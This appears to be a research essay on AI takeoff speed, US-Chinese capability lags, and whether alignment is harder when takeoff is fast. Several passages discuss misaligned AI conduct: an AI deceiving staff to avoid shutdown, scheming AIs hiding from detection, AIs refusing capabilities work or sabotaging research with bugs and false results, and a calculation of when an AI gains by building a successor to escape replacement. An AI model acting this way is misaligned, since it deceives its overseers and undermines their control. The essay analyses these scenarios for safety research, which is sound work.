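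The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also put the gap at eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI's own benchmarks covered cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The model did worse on them than DeepSeek's technical report had suggested. CAISI concluded that Chinese models were losing ground.

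Three months later, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which came third on an independent index run by Artificial Analysis. Scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. The independent ranking is better evidence, because a developer can choose benchmarks that favor its model, and it suggests that the gap was not steadily widening through 2026. In the same month, CAISI judged that another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was probably the best open-weight model when it came out but was still behind the American frontier.

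Epoch AI first estimated the lag of open-weight models in October 2025, at three months or about 7 points. Its second estimate, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), covered models released since January 2026.

| Comparison | Date | Lag | Gap in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and best closed models (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months | 7 |
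| Open-weight and best closed models (Edwards and Emberson) | January–May 2026 | 4 months | 8 |
| Chinese and American models (Epoch AI) | Average since 2023 | 7 months | Not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models (CAISI) | April 2026 | 8 months | Not given |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model released during the period when Epoch AI measured an average open-weight lag of four months. The choice of tests and method can apparently change an estimate by four months. That is more than any trend since 2023 that these figures could show, so an increase from three months to four is too small to mean much.

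The capability gap has grown more clearly, mostly because of the 2024 speed-up. A seven-month lead equaled 3.5 points at the pace before reasoning models, and it now equals about 8. If Chinese developers had sped up when American ones did, the gap would have stayed at 3.5 points and the lead would have shrunk to three months. The actual gap is well above 3.5 points, so the Chinese case fits the pattern in which followers speed up later.

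### Why months are easier to compare than points

A lead measured in months doesn't depend on how the scale is spaced, because stretching one part of it would change the gap in points but not the date when the leader first reached the follower's current score.

Points are less reliable, because Epoch AI re-estimates the index as it adds models and tests. In October 2025, it described 7 points as similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. In the version that includes models from December 2025, those two models are about 3 points apart. The 7-point and 8-point figures for the open-weight gap are therefore on different scales, and the real increase could be larger than it appears.

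Similarly, the same ratio between a leader's and a follower's time horizons can represent a small lead at one level and a large lead at another. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a follower seven months behind a leader with a 27-hour horizon would have a horizon of about 7 hours, but this doesn't mean the leader is four times as capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

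ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's estimates of how long humans take to complete tasks and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change how many months apart the models are.

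### What else could explain these gaps?

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a follower benefit from the leader's progress. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The practice is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

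According to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), a US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese developers would be further behind without access to American models, and a leader that stopped selling its best models could lengthen its lead.

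Distillation could also explain why the lag has been fairly steady in months. A follower can't start until the leader's model is available, and then needs time to collect outputs and train on them. If that takes about the same number of months each time, faster progress at the frontier will widen the capability gap without changing the lead in months.

Chip controls, by contrast, tend to widen the gap. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before Epoch AI's comparison starts, so the comparison includes no period without controls. A chip shortage would hold Chinese developers back at any pace of AI progress. It could hold them back more as American companies install newer chips, which would widen the gap even if AI progress had not sped up.

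Public scores also exclude unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. If a leader holds its best model back for three months and a follower releases straight away, the true lead is three months longer than the public one. A change in how long companies wait before release would look like a change in lead size.

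The most serious limitation is that AI research is not yet fully automated. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take humans two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. OpenAI still described humans as central to the work. Naam uses OpenAI's data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that the length of the real research tasks AI can reliably finish has been growing much more slowly than benchmark trends predict.

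The case for a fast takeoff widening leads depends mainly on one company having a huge AI workforce and keeping its discoveries to itself. Today's AI mostly assists human researchers, and rivals have similar assistants. Better assistants may also speed up overall progress less than one might expect. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, but METR estimated that the company's overall progress had only doubled. If these self-reports are even roughly right, a rival with somewhat weaker AI might not be much slower, at least while humans do the work that limits the overall pace.

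### Earlier technology races

Older races provide more cases, although most of them had no comparable feedback loop. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists when countries first achieved various military and space technologies. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States and a hydrogen bomb 9 months after. It tested the more powerful two-stage design three years after the United States, so the hydrogen bomb lag depends on what counts as the same weapon. The United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik and put a person in space less than a month after Yuri Gagarin's flight. The Soviet Union took about five years to match American missiles that carried several independently targeted warheads.

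These lags are better evidence of how large leads tend to be than of whether the speed of progress affects their size. Most are between a few months and a few years, so nearly all are longer than a takeoff of a few weeks and all are shorter than a takeoff of a decade. The current gap between American and Chinese AI is near the lower end of the range.

Kokotajlo once looked for projects that had been three or more years ahead of serious competitors, because his argument about slow takeoffs depended on such leads being fairly common. In many of the examples people suggested, the competitors had lost interest. NASA is decades ahead in landing people on the moon partly because hardly anyone else was trying, and rivals of the US Air Force put much less money into stealth aircraft. Google's search engine is a better example, although the competitor people named, DuckDuckGo, had far less money.

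Xerox's PARC laboratory is the closest parallel to AI. In the 1970s it gave its researchers their own computers and developed Ethernet and the desktop interface, years before most people had seen anything similar. Its advantage in equipment disappeared once personal computers were mass-produced, because ordinary customers could then buy better machines than the laboratory could build.

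## Is alignment harder in worlds where takeoff is fast?

Whether alignment is harder in fast-takeoff worlds depends on what makes takeoff fast. A sudden jump to a new kind of AI would probably make alignment harder, because methods that worked on the old kind may fail on the new one. But takeoff could also be fast because research is unusually productive, and then alignment research would probably be productive too. Nobody knows which cause is more likely, so the correlation between takeoff speed and alignment difficulty could be positive or negative.

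Both arguments are about intrinsic difficulty, and not about the practical difficulty that a fast takeoff adds by leaving less time.

### How a jump could break alignment methods

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects some team's AI to become good, fairly suddenly, at things far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the AI's abilities will carry over to the new situations but its good behaviour will not.

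Soares illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains AI in video games and simulations. The staff teach it to pursue goals they describe in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and not to strip-mine in Minecraft. It also gives good answers to moral dilemmas, so the staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes far more capable. Its training in realistic thinking still works, but the training to accept shutdown doesn't, and it starts deceiving the staff when that helps it stay on.

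Soares attributes the asymmetry to the fact that accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal. Many different training tasks therefore teach an AI the same lessons about how to reason, and a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, as arithmetic underlies every fact about counting apples. Nothing comparable pulls the AI's goals towards the ones its makers intended.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) also expects fast takeoff and hard alignment, but for different reasons. He thinks human brains have a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models lack, and that somebody will eventually discover it. He guesses that once AI built on this core does anything impressive, superintelligence will be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years.

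The companion post, *Foom & Doom 2*, explains why such AI would be harder to align. An LLM gets most of its competence from predicting text that people wrote, and it also picks up human habits, including decent ones, from that text. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to get its competence from reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score that programmers write in code. If this AI saw a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that queuing gets you ice cream, but it would not become inclined to queue politely itself. Nobody yet knows how to write a score that makes kindness rewarding for its own sake. Without one, Byrnes expects the AI to treat people as things to manipulate.

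In both accounts, the jump makes takeoff faster and alignment harder. But a new kind of AI could also be easier to align than the old one, and LLMs are a recent example. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, recalling that advanced AI had once seemed likely to come from training agents from scratch in games, which would have left them knowing little about human values. LLMs arrived already knowing a lot about what people care about, which in his view made alignment much easier. Byrnes's prediction therefore depends on the next kind of AI resembling those game-playing agents, not just on its being built by a different method.

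Alignment could also get harder without a jump. Byrnes thinks LLMs will become more dangerous if companies rely more on reinforcement learning and less on imitation, a shift they can make gradually. The reasoning models that appeared in 2024 may be a small example. Companies trained them by reinforcement learning on tasks with answers a computer can check, and progress on Epoch AI's index sped up around the same time. Byrnes cites reports from heavy users that these models lied and cheated more than the previous generation. If these reports are right, one change in training may have both sped up AI progress and made models behave worse, without a jump.

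This single case is the closest thing to a real observation of takeoff speed and alignment difficulty rising together, but the evidence about behaviour is anecdotal. Some of the early training tasks also had bugs that let models succeed by cheating, and Byrnes presumes that companies will fix them.

### How much of the extra difficulty is intrinsic?

A jump in AI capabilities makes alignment intrinsically harder if it makes old alignment methods useless, because researchers then have to do more research in total to find new ones. A jump also creates a practical problem by affecting when the research can happen. One commenter on *three possibilities about AI alignment which are orthogonal to takeoff speed* points out that AI might become able to help with alignment only after the jump, so the help would arrive at the same time as the danger.

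Soares's pessimism is largely of this practical kind. He complains that people wrongly think he considers alignment extraordinarily difficult technically, when he sees it as a fairly normal scientific problem, of a sort that humanity has solved before. He worries that hardly anyone works on the parts he considers central, and that people probably have to master them before they have much experience with generally intelligent AI. If researchers had fifty years and could safely fail a few times, he might well expect them to succeed. So although Soares is often counted among those who expect fast takeoff and hard alignment, his views are weaker evidence of a link between fast takeoff and intrinsic difficulty than they first appear.

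A takeoff can also be fast without being sudden. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that even a fairly fast takeoff is safer if it is continuous, because each generation of AI can help align the next, as GPT-5 might help align GPT-6. If a year's progress comes in ten small steps, a method has to survive only one small step before researchers can check it, whereas one big step gives them no chance to check. The takeoff is equally fast in both cases, but the argument about broken methods applies only to the big step.

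### Evolution as evidence for both

Human evolution is the usual analogy for a jump in capability that breaks alignment. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to leave as many descendants as possible. This worked tolerably well for a long time, because hunger and sexual desire led to descendants. Then humans became much smarter and invented condoms, which let them satisfy sexual desire without having children.

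Soares draws two lessons about AI from human evolution. Humans broke sharply from the earlier trend in what animals could do, for example by flying faster and higher than any bird, so AI may also make a sudden leap in ability. And humans didn't start wanting to have as many descendants as possible when they became able to work out how, so a leap in AI's ability may leave it with goals its makers never intended. The commenter on *three possibilities about AI alignment which are orthogonal to takeoff speed* cites Soares's use of the same history for both lessons as a reason to expect fast takeoff and hard alignment to go together.

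The analogy between AI training and evolution is a legitimate reason for a forecaster's beliefs about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty to be correlated. Someone who becomes convinced that the two processes are very similar should raise their probability of both a leap in capabilities and misplaced goals. How strong the correlation should be depends on how likely the analogy is to hold for one of these outcomes but not the other.

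The analogy with human evolution is used to argue both that AI abilities could leap suddenly and that AI goals could go wrong, and an objection to one argument often leaves the other intact. One reply that Soares lists is that humans pulled ahead because they invented culture. If that is right, AI trained on human writing already has the benefit of culture, and we shouldn't expect the same leap again. But people's use of condoms would still show that goals can differ from what natural selection favoured. Another reply, that natural selection was not a very intelligent optimiser, weakens both arguments. Clever engineers might steadily find abilities that evolution stumbled on late, and they can also foresee that goals may go wrong and adjust the training. Soares grants that foresight gives humans a better chance than natural selection had.

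Byrnes accepts the argument from evolution more readily for fast takeoff than for hard alignment. He relies on the brain as proof that a compact, general learning method exists, since its design has to fit in a small genome and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. But in *Foom & Doom 2* he lists the evolution analogy among three disagreements with Yudkowsky that leave him less pessimistic about alignment.

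### Distinct variables can still be correlated

*Three possibilities about AI alignment which are orthogonal to takeoff speed* and a commenter on it disagree about whether alignment is harder when takeoff is fast. The commenter said that pessimists like Yudkowsky distrust current alignment methods largely because they expect a discontinuity, and that the more gradual someone expects progress to be, the more they should trust those methods.

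The author replied that how hard alignment is and how much time we have are conceptually distinct, and that neither is directly related to takeoff speed. For instance, AI might reach human level and free people from nearly all work, then stall for years until someone found a new approach, which could lead to either a slow or a fast takeoff.

Takeoff speed and alignment difficulty are distinct, but they can still be correlated, as people's age and the greyness of their hair are. The stalled-AI example shows that AI could arrive early without taking off quickly. It doesn't show that a fast takeoff is equally likely whether alignment is hard or easy, which is what "orthogonal" would have to mean for someone assigning probabilities.

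The disagreement is partly about definitions. The author defined takeoff speed as roughly the time between near-human AI and a discontinuous jump in capability. On that definition, every takeoff ends in a jump, which would put old alignment methods at risk at any speed, so takeoff speed would be weak evidence about how hard alignment is. If takeoff instead runs from human level to far beyond it, a jump along the way shortens it, so takeoffs with a jump will tend to be fast.

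The commenter also asked whether anyone could consistently expect a discontinuity and still think current methods can work. The answer was a tentative yes, provided that AI can do useful alignment research before the jump. By late 2026 that condition looked more plausible, since OpenAI's agents had become much better at research tasks, though alignment research may need judgement that those tasks don't. The author was unsure that the two views were compatible. That doubt is hard to reconcile with the post's title, because if a jump rules out current methods, whatever makes a jump likely also makes hard alignment likely.

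### High returns could speed up both kinds of research

The argument that fast takeoff goes with easy alignment appeared in a September 2025 discussion under Raemon's *The title is reasonable* (2025), a post about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, suggested that if AI capabilities research runs into diminishing returns, safety research probably does too. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said he mostly agreed. He reasoned that a slower takeoff is a sign of lower returns to research, and so a sign that alignment will take more work.

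One common cause Greenblatt mentions is whether small experiments and theory generalise. If results from small models reliably hold for large ones, a company can test thousands of ideas for making AI smarter without paying for thousands of huge training runs, so progress is fast. Alignment researchers can test thousands of ideas for making AI honest in the same way. If small models are a poor guide, both groups have to wait for a few expensive experiments.

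Returns to research can make an enormous difference to how much work is needed. Suppose that alignment methods double in quality r times whenever total alignment research doubles (Forethought's measure of returns), and that they have to double six times before highly capable AI is safe. Total alignment research must then grow by a factor of 2^(6/r):

| Returns to alignment research | Growth needed in total alignment research |
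|---|---|
| 2 | 8 times |
| 1 | 64 times |
| 0.5 | 4,096 times |

Halving the returns squares the factor, so even a modest correlation between returns in the two fields could make intrinsic difficulty differ greatly between fast and slow takeoffs.

If AI capabilities also need six doublings, with the same returns, total capability research must also grow 8, 64 or 4,096 times. The company then has to devote the same share of its new research to alignment in each case. A fast takeoff gives it less time but correspondingly less research to do, so the two effects could cancel out. This works only for research that AI can speed up. A safety review that waits for a board meeting or a regulator takes as long as before, so a fast takeoff would still make it harder to fit in.

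It is very uncertain how much work is needed. In the same discussion, Greenblatt first imagined a million AIs, somewhat smarter than humans, each working on alignment for 100 years. He later gave a rough best guess closer to 100,000 AIs working for 20 years, which he thought might eliminate most of the risk. When another participant pointed out that the second figure was 50 times smaller, Greenblatt said the difference was within his margin of error. His analysis combined an estimate of this kind with uncertainty about takeoff speed, and he acknowledged that it didn't account for the correlation Lifland had raised, which matters for the chance of success as well as the amount of work.

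### Are the returns really shared?

Lifland claimed only that the returns should be "at least somewhat correlated", because many alignment activities using roughly current methods seem to succeed or fail for the same reasons as capability work. This makes sense, since both involve training large models and measuring what changed. One objection is that alignment researchers often can't tell whether they have succeeded, while capability researchers usually can.

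Greenblatt and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued about this in Raemon's comment section, focusing on the point when AI is good enough to take over safety research from humans. Shah thought alignment gets worse feedback today mainly because capability researchers can study existing systems, while alignment researchers are mostly waiting for future ones. He expected much of this difference to be gone by that point, and he thought capability research would also involve tasks that are hard to check.

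Greenblatt replied that one difference would remain, because an AI that is scheming (secretly working against its makers) tries to avoid detection. This makes scheming awkward to study when the AI being studied is more capable than the AI studying it, a problem that doesn't arise when making an AI better at mathematics.

Shah accepted this for research into what causes scheming. But he thought such research probably wouldn't also need to work with very long tasks, as capability research will. He also argued that several kinds of alignment research can progress without a schemer to study. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a model, can learn a lot from models that aren't scheming. Researchers who design safeguards can test them on models they have told to misbehave. Buck Shlegeris, a colleague of Greenblatt's, added that it's unclear whether this progress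 would reduce the danger from scheming.

Greenblatt supposed that safety research goes badly wrong while capability research continues in 10% of worlds, and that the reverse happens in another 10%. Shah thought 20% was very high for exactly one of them going wrong, because he saw no structural difference between them big enough to make that happen so often. If the two failures were independent, each would need a probability of about 11% to produce Greenblatt's figures. Shah expected both to fail together more often than independence implies, as would be expected if the two kinds of research had shared returns.

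Shah's argument applies well to most everyday alignment work but less well to scheming, which is a large part of why some people think alignment is hard. If the main obstacle is catching an AI that hides its intentions, the total amount of alignment research may depend mostly on that obstacle, and high returns elsewhere would help less. Fast takeoff and easy alignment are therefore probably correlated, but only modestly. This leaves aside whether AI would hold back from improving itself while alignment was unsolved.

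### The simple-core objection

Greenblatt himself described an exception to the returns argument, a world where intelligence has a small, simple core that people can largely work out from first principles. He thought alignment would be harder in that world, even though capability research would have extraordinary returns and takeoff would be very fast.

He didn't explain why in that comment, but Byrnes and Soares offer reasons. If a few people could go from an unimpressive prototype to superintelligence in 30 person-years or less, alignment researchers would have hardly any weaker versions to practise on. And if Soares is right about the structure of good thinking, the way an AI reasons would be simple but there would be no similarly simple rule for what it should want, so the simplicity would help capability researchers but not alignment researchers.

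It isn't obvious that simplicity would favour capabilities so heavily. A method derived from first principles should be easier to understand than a network of billions of numbers that nobody designed, and understanding how an AI learns its goals might be most of what people need to choose them. The exception requires people to understand the core well enough to build it but not well enough to choose its goals, which could easily happen. Byrnes, who studies how to write a suitable score for brain-like AI, still calls it an unsolved problem.

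It is also uncertain whether such a core exists. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with huge profit potential, since people have usually found the big improvements already. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The Riemann hypothesis was still unproven when he wrote in June 2025, despite a million-dollar prize, but he points out that the eventual proof might still be simple.

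Byrnes expects LLMs to help discover the new kind of AI only as ordinary research tools do. If LLMs instead discover it largely by themselves, the jump will start in a world that already has a lot of capable AI. Byrnes replies that he would still worry about what comes after the jump, whether people or LLMs make the discovery. But the discovery would be less of a surprise, and alignment researchers would have better help from AI than he expects.

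### How the sign can flip

Both arguments can be correct, because they are about different causes of fast takeoff. If a forecaster gives some weight to each, the combined result depends on how likely a jump is.

Suppose a jump always makes takeoff fast, and alignment is hard in 80% of worlds with a jump. Suppose also that takeoff is fast in half of the worlds without a jump, because returns to research are high. Among the worlds without a jump, alignment is hard in 20% of those with fast takeoff and 60% of those with slow takeoff. These invented numbers give each argument a strong effect.

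If the chance of a jump is 20%, the chance of fast takeoff is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The chance of fast takeoff with hard alignment is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.24. Alignment is therefore hard in 0.24 / 0.6 = 40% of the fast-takeoff worlds, compared with 60% of the slow ones, so fast takeoff goes with easy alignment. Repeating the calculation for other chances gives:

| Chance of a jump | Chance of fast takeoff | Alignment hard if takeoff is fast | Alignment hard if takeoff is slow | Correlation of fast with hard |
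|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 20% | 60% | −0.41 |
| 20% | 60% | 40% | 60% | −0.20 |
| 50% | 75% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 90% | 73% | 60% | +0.09 |

The correlation between takeoff speed and alignment difficulty changes sign when the probability of a jump crosses 50%. Two forecasters who agree on how jumps and returns work could therefore still disagree about whether fast takeoff is bad news for alignment, only because one thinks a jump is more likely.

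The result also depends on how often a jump makes alignment hard. If a jump does so 55% of the time instead of 80%, fast takeoff is correlated with easy alignment no matter how likely a jump is, because alignment is then hard less often in both kinds of fast-takeoff world than in slow-takeoff worlds. Leike's point about LLMs matters here, because the jump argument is much weaker if a new kind of AI is about as likely to help alignment as to hurt it.

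If a forecaster thinks a fast takeoff has a 50% chance of coming through a jump rather than a smooth acceleration, their correlation between takeoff speed and alignment difficulty is zero. They should still update once they see how a fast takeoff happens, raising the chance that alignment is hard to 80% after a visible jump or lowering it to 20% after an equally fast but smooth acceleration. Whether AI progress jumps or accelerates smoothly is therefore much stronger evidence about alignment difficulty than its speed.

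The acceleration that Epoch AI and METR have measured so far looks fairly smooth, with no single jump. Byrnes would say that trends in LLMs aren't evidence about a different kind of AI. That is fair, but LLMs might reach superintelligence first, and then the other kind's jump would come too late to affect takeoff. Byrnes didn't expect LLMs ever to reach superintelligence. Their progress since June 2025 makes it harder to be as confident of that as he was, so a fast takeoff without a jump now seems more likely than it did then.

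Soares has a different objection to relying on the trend. He expects AI to look increasingly well behaved before the sharp left turn, so neither smooth progress nor good behaviour would change his mind much. He admits this is inconvenient, because people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting him until it is too late. Both the chance of a jump and the sign of the correlation are therefore likely to remain matters of judgement.

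### What experts' opinions can add

No published survey seems to have measured the same experts' views on both takeoff speed and intrinsic alignment difficulty and reported how they correlate. The available surveys are mostly about overall risk. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* covers 75 safety and governance researchers who responded in August 2020, and mainly found that they disagreed considerably about which scenarios were likely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked 111 AI experts about their knowledge of safety research, their beliefs about the risks, and how particular arguments changed their minds. Overall worry doesn't reveal how views on speed and difficulty are related, because someone who expects a fast takeoff and moderately hard alignment may be as worried as someone who expects a slow takeoff and very hard alignment.

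Informal evidence suggests that opinions on takeoff speed and alignment difficulty cluster. Greenblatt mentioned a correlation across people as another complication for the returns argument. He wrote that people associate hard alignment with slower takeoff, but he presumably meant faster, because he offered this as a reason against linking hard alignment with slower takeoff. One commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* compared only two worlds. The first, which the commenter named after Yudkowsky, has a fast takeoff and hard alignment. In the second, computing power and money limit AI, and alignment is "just tricky". The commenter acknowledged that other worlds were possible, but didn't consider a fast takeoff with easy alignment or a slow one with hard alignment.

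People's views on takeoff speed and alignment difficulty may be correlated partly because both reflect a general expectation about whether AI will change suddenly or gradually. Someone who expects AI's reasoning to become general suddenly tends to expect sudden changes in its speed of improvement and its ability to deceive as well. These are separate claims, since AI could become general suddenly but deceptive only gradually, though people seem to carry the assumption from one to the next. If fifty researchers expect both fast takeoff and difficult alignment because they share one intuition about sudden change, a planner should give their agreement much less weight than fifty separate investigations.

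Selection can distort the picture in the opposite direction. Suppose there are 100 experts, with 25 holding each combination of fast or slow takeoff and hard or easy alignment, so the two opinions are unrelated. The 25 who expect slow takeoff and easy alignment see little to worry about and leave AI safety. Among the 75 who remain, everyone who expects a slow takeoff thinks alignment is hard, but only half of those who expect a fast takeoff do. A survey of safety researchers would then show a correlation between expecting fast takeoff and expecting easy alignment, even if none of them believes the two are connected.

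## Would hard alignment slow AI's self-improvement and adoption?

Hard alignment would probably slow the adoption of AI in high-stakes work, but it is less likely to slow self-improvement much. An AI that couldn't align a smarter successor might have reason not to build one, but its developers could overrule it. Misalignment would also slow adoption or self-improvement only if someone noticed it.

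Hard alignment could itself slow AI's self-improvement and adoption. If it does, fast takeoff should tend to go with easy alignment. This differs from the arguments about jumps and returns to research, in which common causes affect both takeoff speed and alignment difficulty.

### Why an AI might not improve itself

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. An AI that builds a smarter AI takes the same risk that people do when they build one, since the new system may have different goals and enough power to pursue them. Many other accounts of AI risk assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with nearly any goal. Salib uses words like "want" and "fear" only as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act.

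The forum post *If alignment is hard then so is self improvement* argues that if people can only build misaligned AI, and that AI can't solve alignment either, it won't risk improving itself. A fast takeoff led by misaligned AI would then be very unlikely.

An AI that gives its successor a copy of its own goal can still end up competing with it. Salib's example is an AI that developers trained to make paperclips. If its goal is to maximise the paperclips that it makes itself, a successor with a copy of that goal will compete with it for steel. The AI could instead give itself and its successor one shared score, so that neither gains at the other's expense. But this may also fail, because an AI doesn't necessarily adopt the goal its makers scored it on.

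In one experiment Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Training always included more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers then tested the AI with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although half were useless. To improve itself without losing its goals, an AI like this would have to pass on its preference for keys to the improved version. That preference is spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret, so the AI would first need to solve one of the main problems that human alignment researchers face.

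Salib thinks the outcome depends on which of three abilities AI gains first: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, or aligning the improved version. He expects AI to recognise the risk first and solve alignment last, because most people can follow the argument that smarter AI is dangerous, only a few can advance AI, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4 could already explain the danger. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off at around human ability, at least if the choice is left to AI, and resume once AI has solved alignment.

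If alignment were easier than improving AI, there would be no such stall. Salib points out that this would be good news, because people can already improve AI and so would probably solve alignment soon. His argument therefore implies that the harder alignment intrinsically is, the longer self-improvement would stall.

The stall might still be short. One commenter on *If alignment is hard then so is self improvement* calls the problem a speed bump, but hopes it is a large one. Suppose the remaining alignment research would take human researchers 20 years. AI that thinks 30 times as fast, as in Forethought's model, would need eight months if it never had to wait for experiments. On the same assumptions, the stall would last ten years only if the research would take humans 300 years.

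METR estimates that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, even though nobody has solved alignment. This doesn't fully test Salib's prediction, because current models mostly do the research people ask for. But it shows that AI can help build its successors without first knowing how to align them.

### Can AI improve without changing its goals?

An AI could run on faster chips, or run more copies of itself, without changing its network. Several commenters on Salib's forum version of the paper made this point. One said that if they were a mind running on silicon, they would happily accept better processors and more memory but would hesitate to alter their own core algorithms.

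Salib replies that copies can be rivals too. Developers usually reward an AI for what it does itself, so its goals probably refer to itself. Two copies that each want to bend as much metal as possible themselves will compete for metal. Large groups also behave in ways that none of their members intended, as corporations do. To get faster hardware, the AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people would probably notice. A large enough increase in speed could also change how the AI behaves.

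These answers are not very convincing. An AI could delete each copy once that copy finished its task, as another commenter suggested, which would leave little time for goals to diverge. The AI also wouldn't need its own factory if its developer kept buying chips for it. Salib conceded in the comments that a modest increase in speed carries less risk, but he doubted that such safe changes would transform what AI can do.

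Forethought's model suggests that running more copies of an AI, and running them faster, could achieve a lot, since this provides the initial burst of research in the model's takeoff. Progress after that depends on better software. Some software improvements would let the same AI run on less compute, but others would involve training new networks, and Salib's argument applies to those.

### Is alignment easier for an AI than for people?

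An AI improving itself may face an easier alignment problem than its makers did. A reply to the forum post *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM* ("foom" is slang for extremely fast self-improvement) points out that an AI could inspect itself closely and experiment on copies. It would also be making something similar to itself, while people are trying to put human values into something alien.

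A simple goal would also help an AI align its successor, but only by solving the problem of deciding what to ask for. People struggle to say what they value, and they disagree with each other, but an AI that cares only about paperclips can state its goal in one line. It still has to get its successor to adopt that goal, and the experiment with keys shows that training can go wrong even when the goal is simple. The AI could count how many paperclips its successor makes, but a successor with a different goal could make paperclips until the tests were over.

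An AI could also improve only the parts of itself that don't affect its values. A commenter on *If alignment is hard then so is self improvement* thinks this is much easier than finding exactly where the values are. Someone else asked how the AI could avoid changing its values without knowing where they are. The AI could probably add a calculator or a search engine safely, but changes to how it plans are more likely to affect what it pursues.

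A comment on another forum post, *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, makes a better case for careful self-improvement. It argues that the first AI as good at research as a top human could choose its own new training material, much as a person decides what to study. The AI could also start from the method that produced it, which, from its own point of view, has already created one AI with the right goals. The commenter accepts that being careful would slow self-improvement, but guesses that a lead of a few months would be enough to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

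An AI could have reason to build a smarter successor without being certain that the successor would share its most important goals, because the successor's extra power could outweigh the risk that it doesn't. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of achieving its goals if it does nothing, because its developer will soon replace it. A successor would have a 20% chance of sharing those goals and, if it did, a 90% chance of achieving them. Building the successor would then give the AI a 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% chance of success. The AI should refuse only if its chance without a successor were above 18%.

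Salib's argument therefore applies best to an AI that is already secure. Companies replace their models often, so an AI that refuses to build a successor may only be letting someone else choose one.

### What if developers press on?

Salib grants that people could push AI beyond human level against its wishes. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* urges AI to refuse such work, but concedes that this may achieve nothing, because a company can retrain an AI that refuses until it cooperates. One commenter adds that developers could stop the AI from deliberately doing poor research by using "control" methods, which are designed to get useful work out of an AI that may be uncooperative.

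Salib thinks AI might resist by adding bugs to code, spoiling data or producing false results that lead researchers down dead ends. The first few AIs able to do this might coordinate more easily than people can, because they could show each other their code or recognise that they are identical copies. Such sabotage would slow takeoff, but only if the AIs were skilled enough to keep it up while their developers looked for the cause.

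Competition gives AI a reason to cooperate with its developers, because refusing to do capabilities research gains it little if it expects a rival company's AI to continue. Human developers keep racing for the same reason. Companies will also tend to keep the models that are most productive at AI research. A commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* notes that this favours AI that believes its alignment methods work, whether or not they do.

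The closest thing to an observed refusal comes from role-playing exercises in which people play AI systems, companies and governments. In one, the misaligned AIs refused to improve themselves because they didn't think they could control the result. In another, an American AI stopped working on capabilities until its company put people it trusted in charge, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. These exercises show that people find Salib's reasoning natural when they imagine being an AI, but they are weak evidence of what an AI would do, especially one that a company had trained not to refuse.

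### Are misaligned AIs worse at research?

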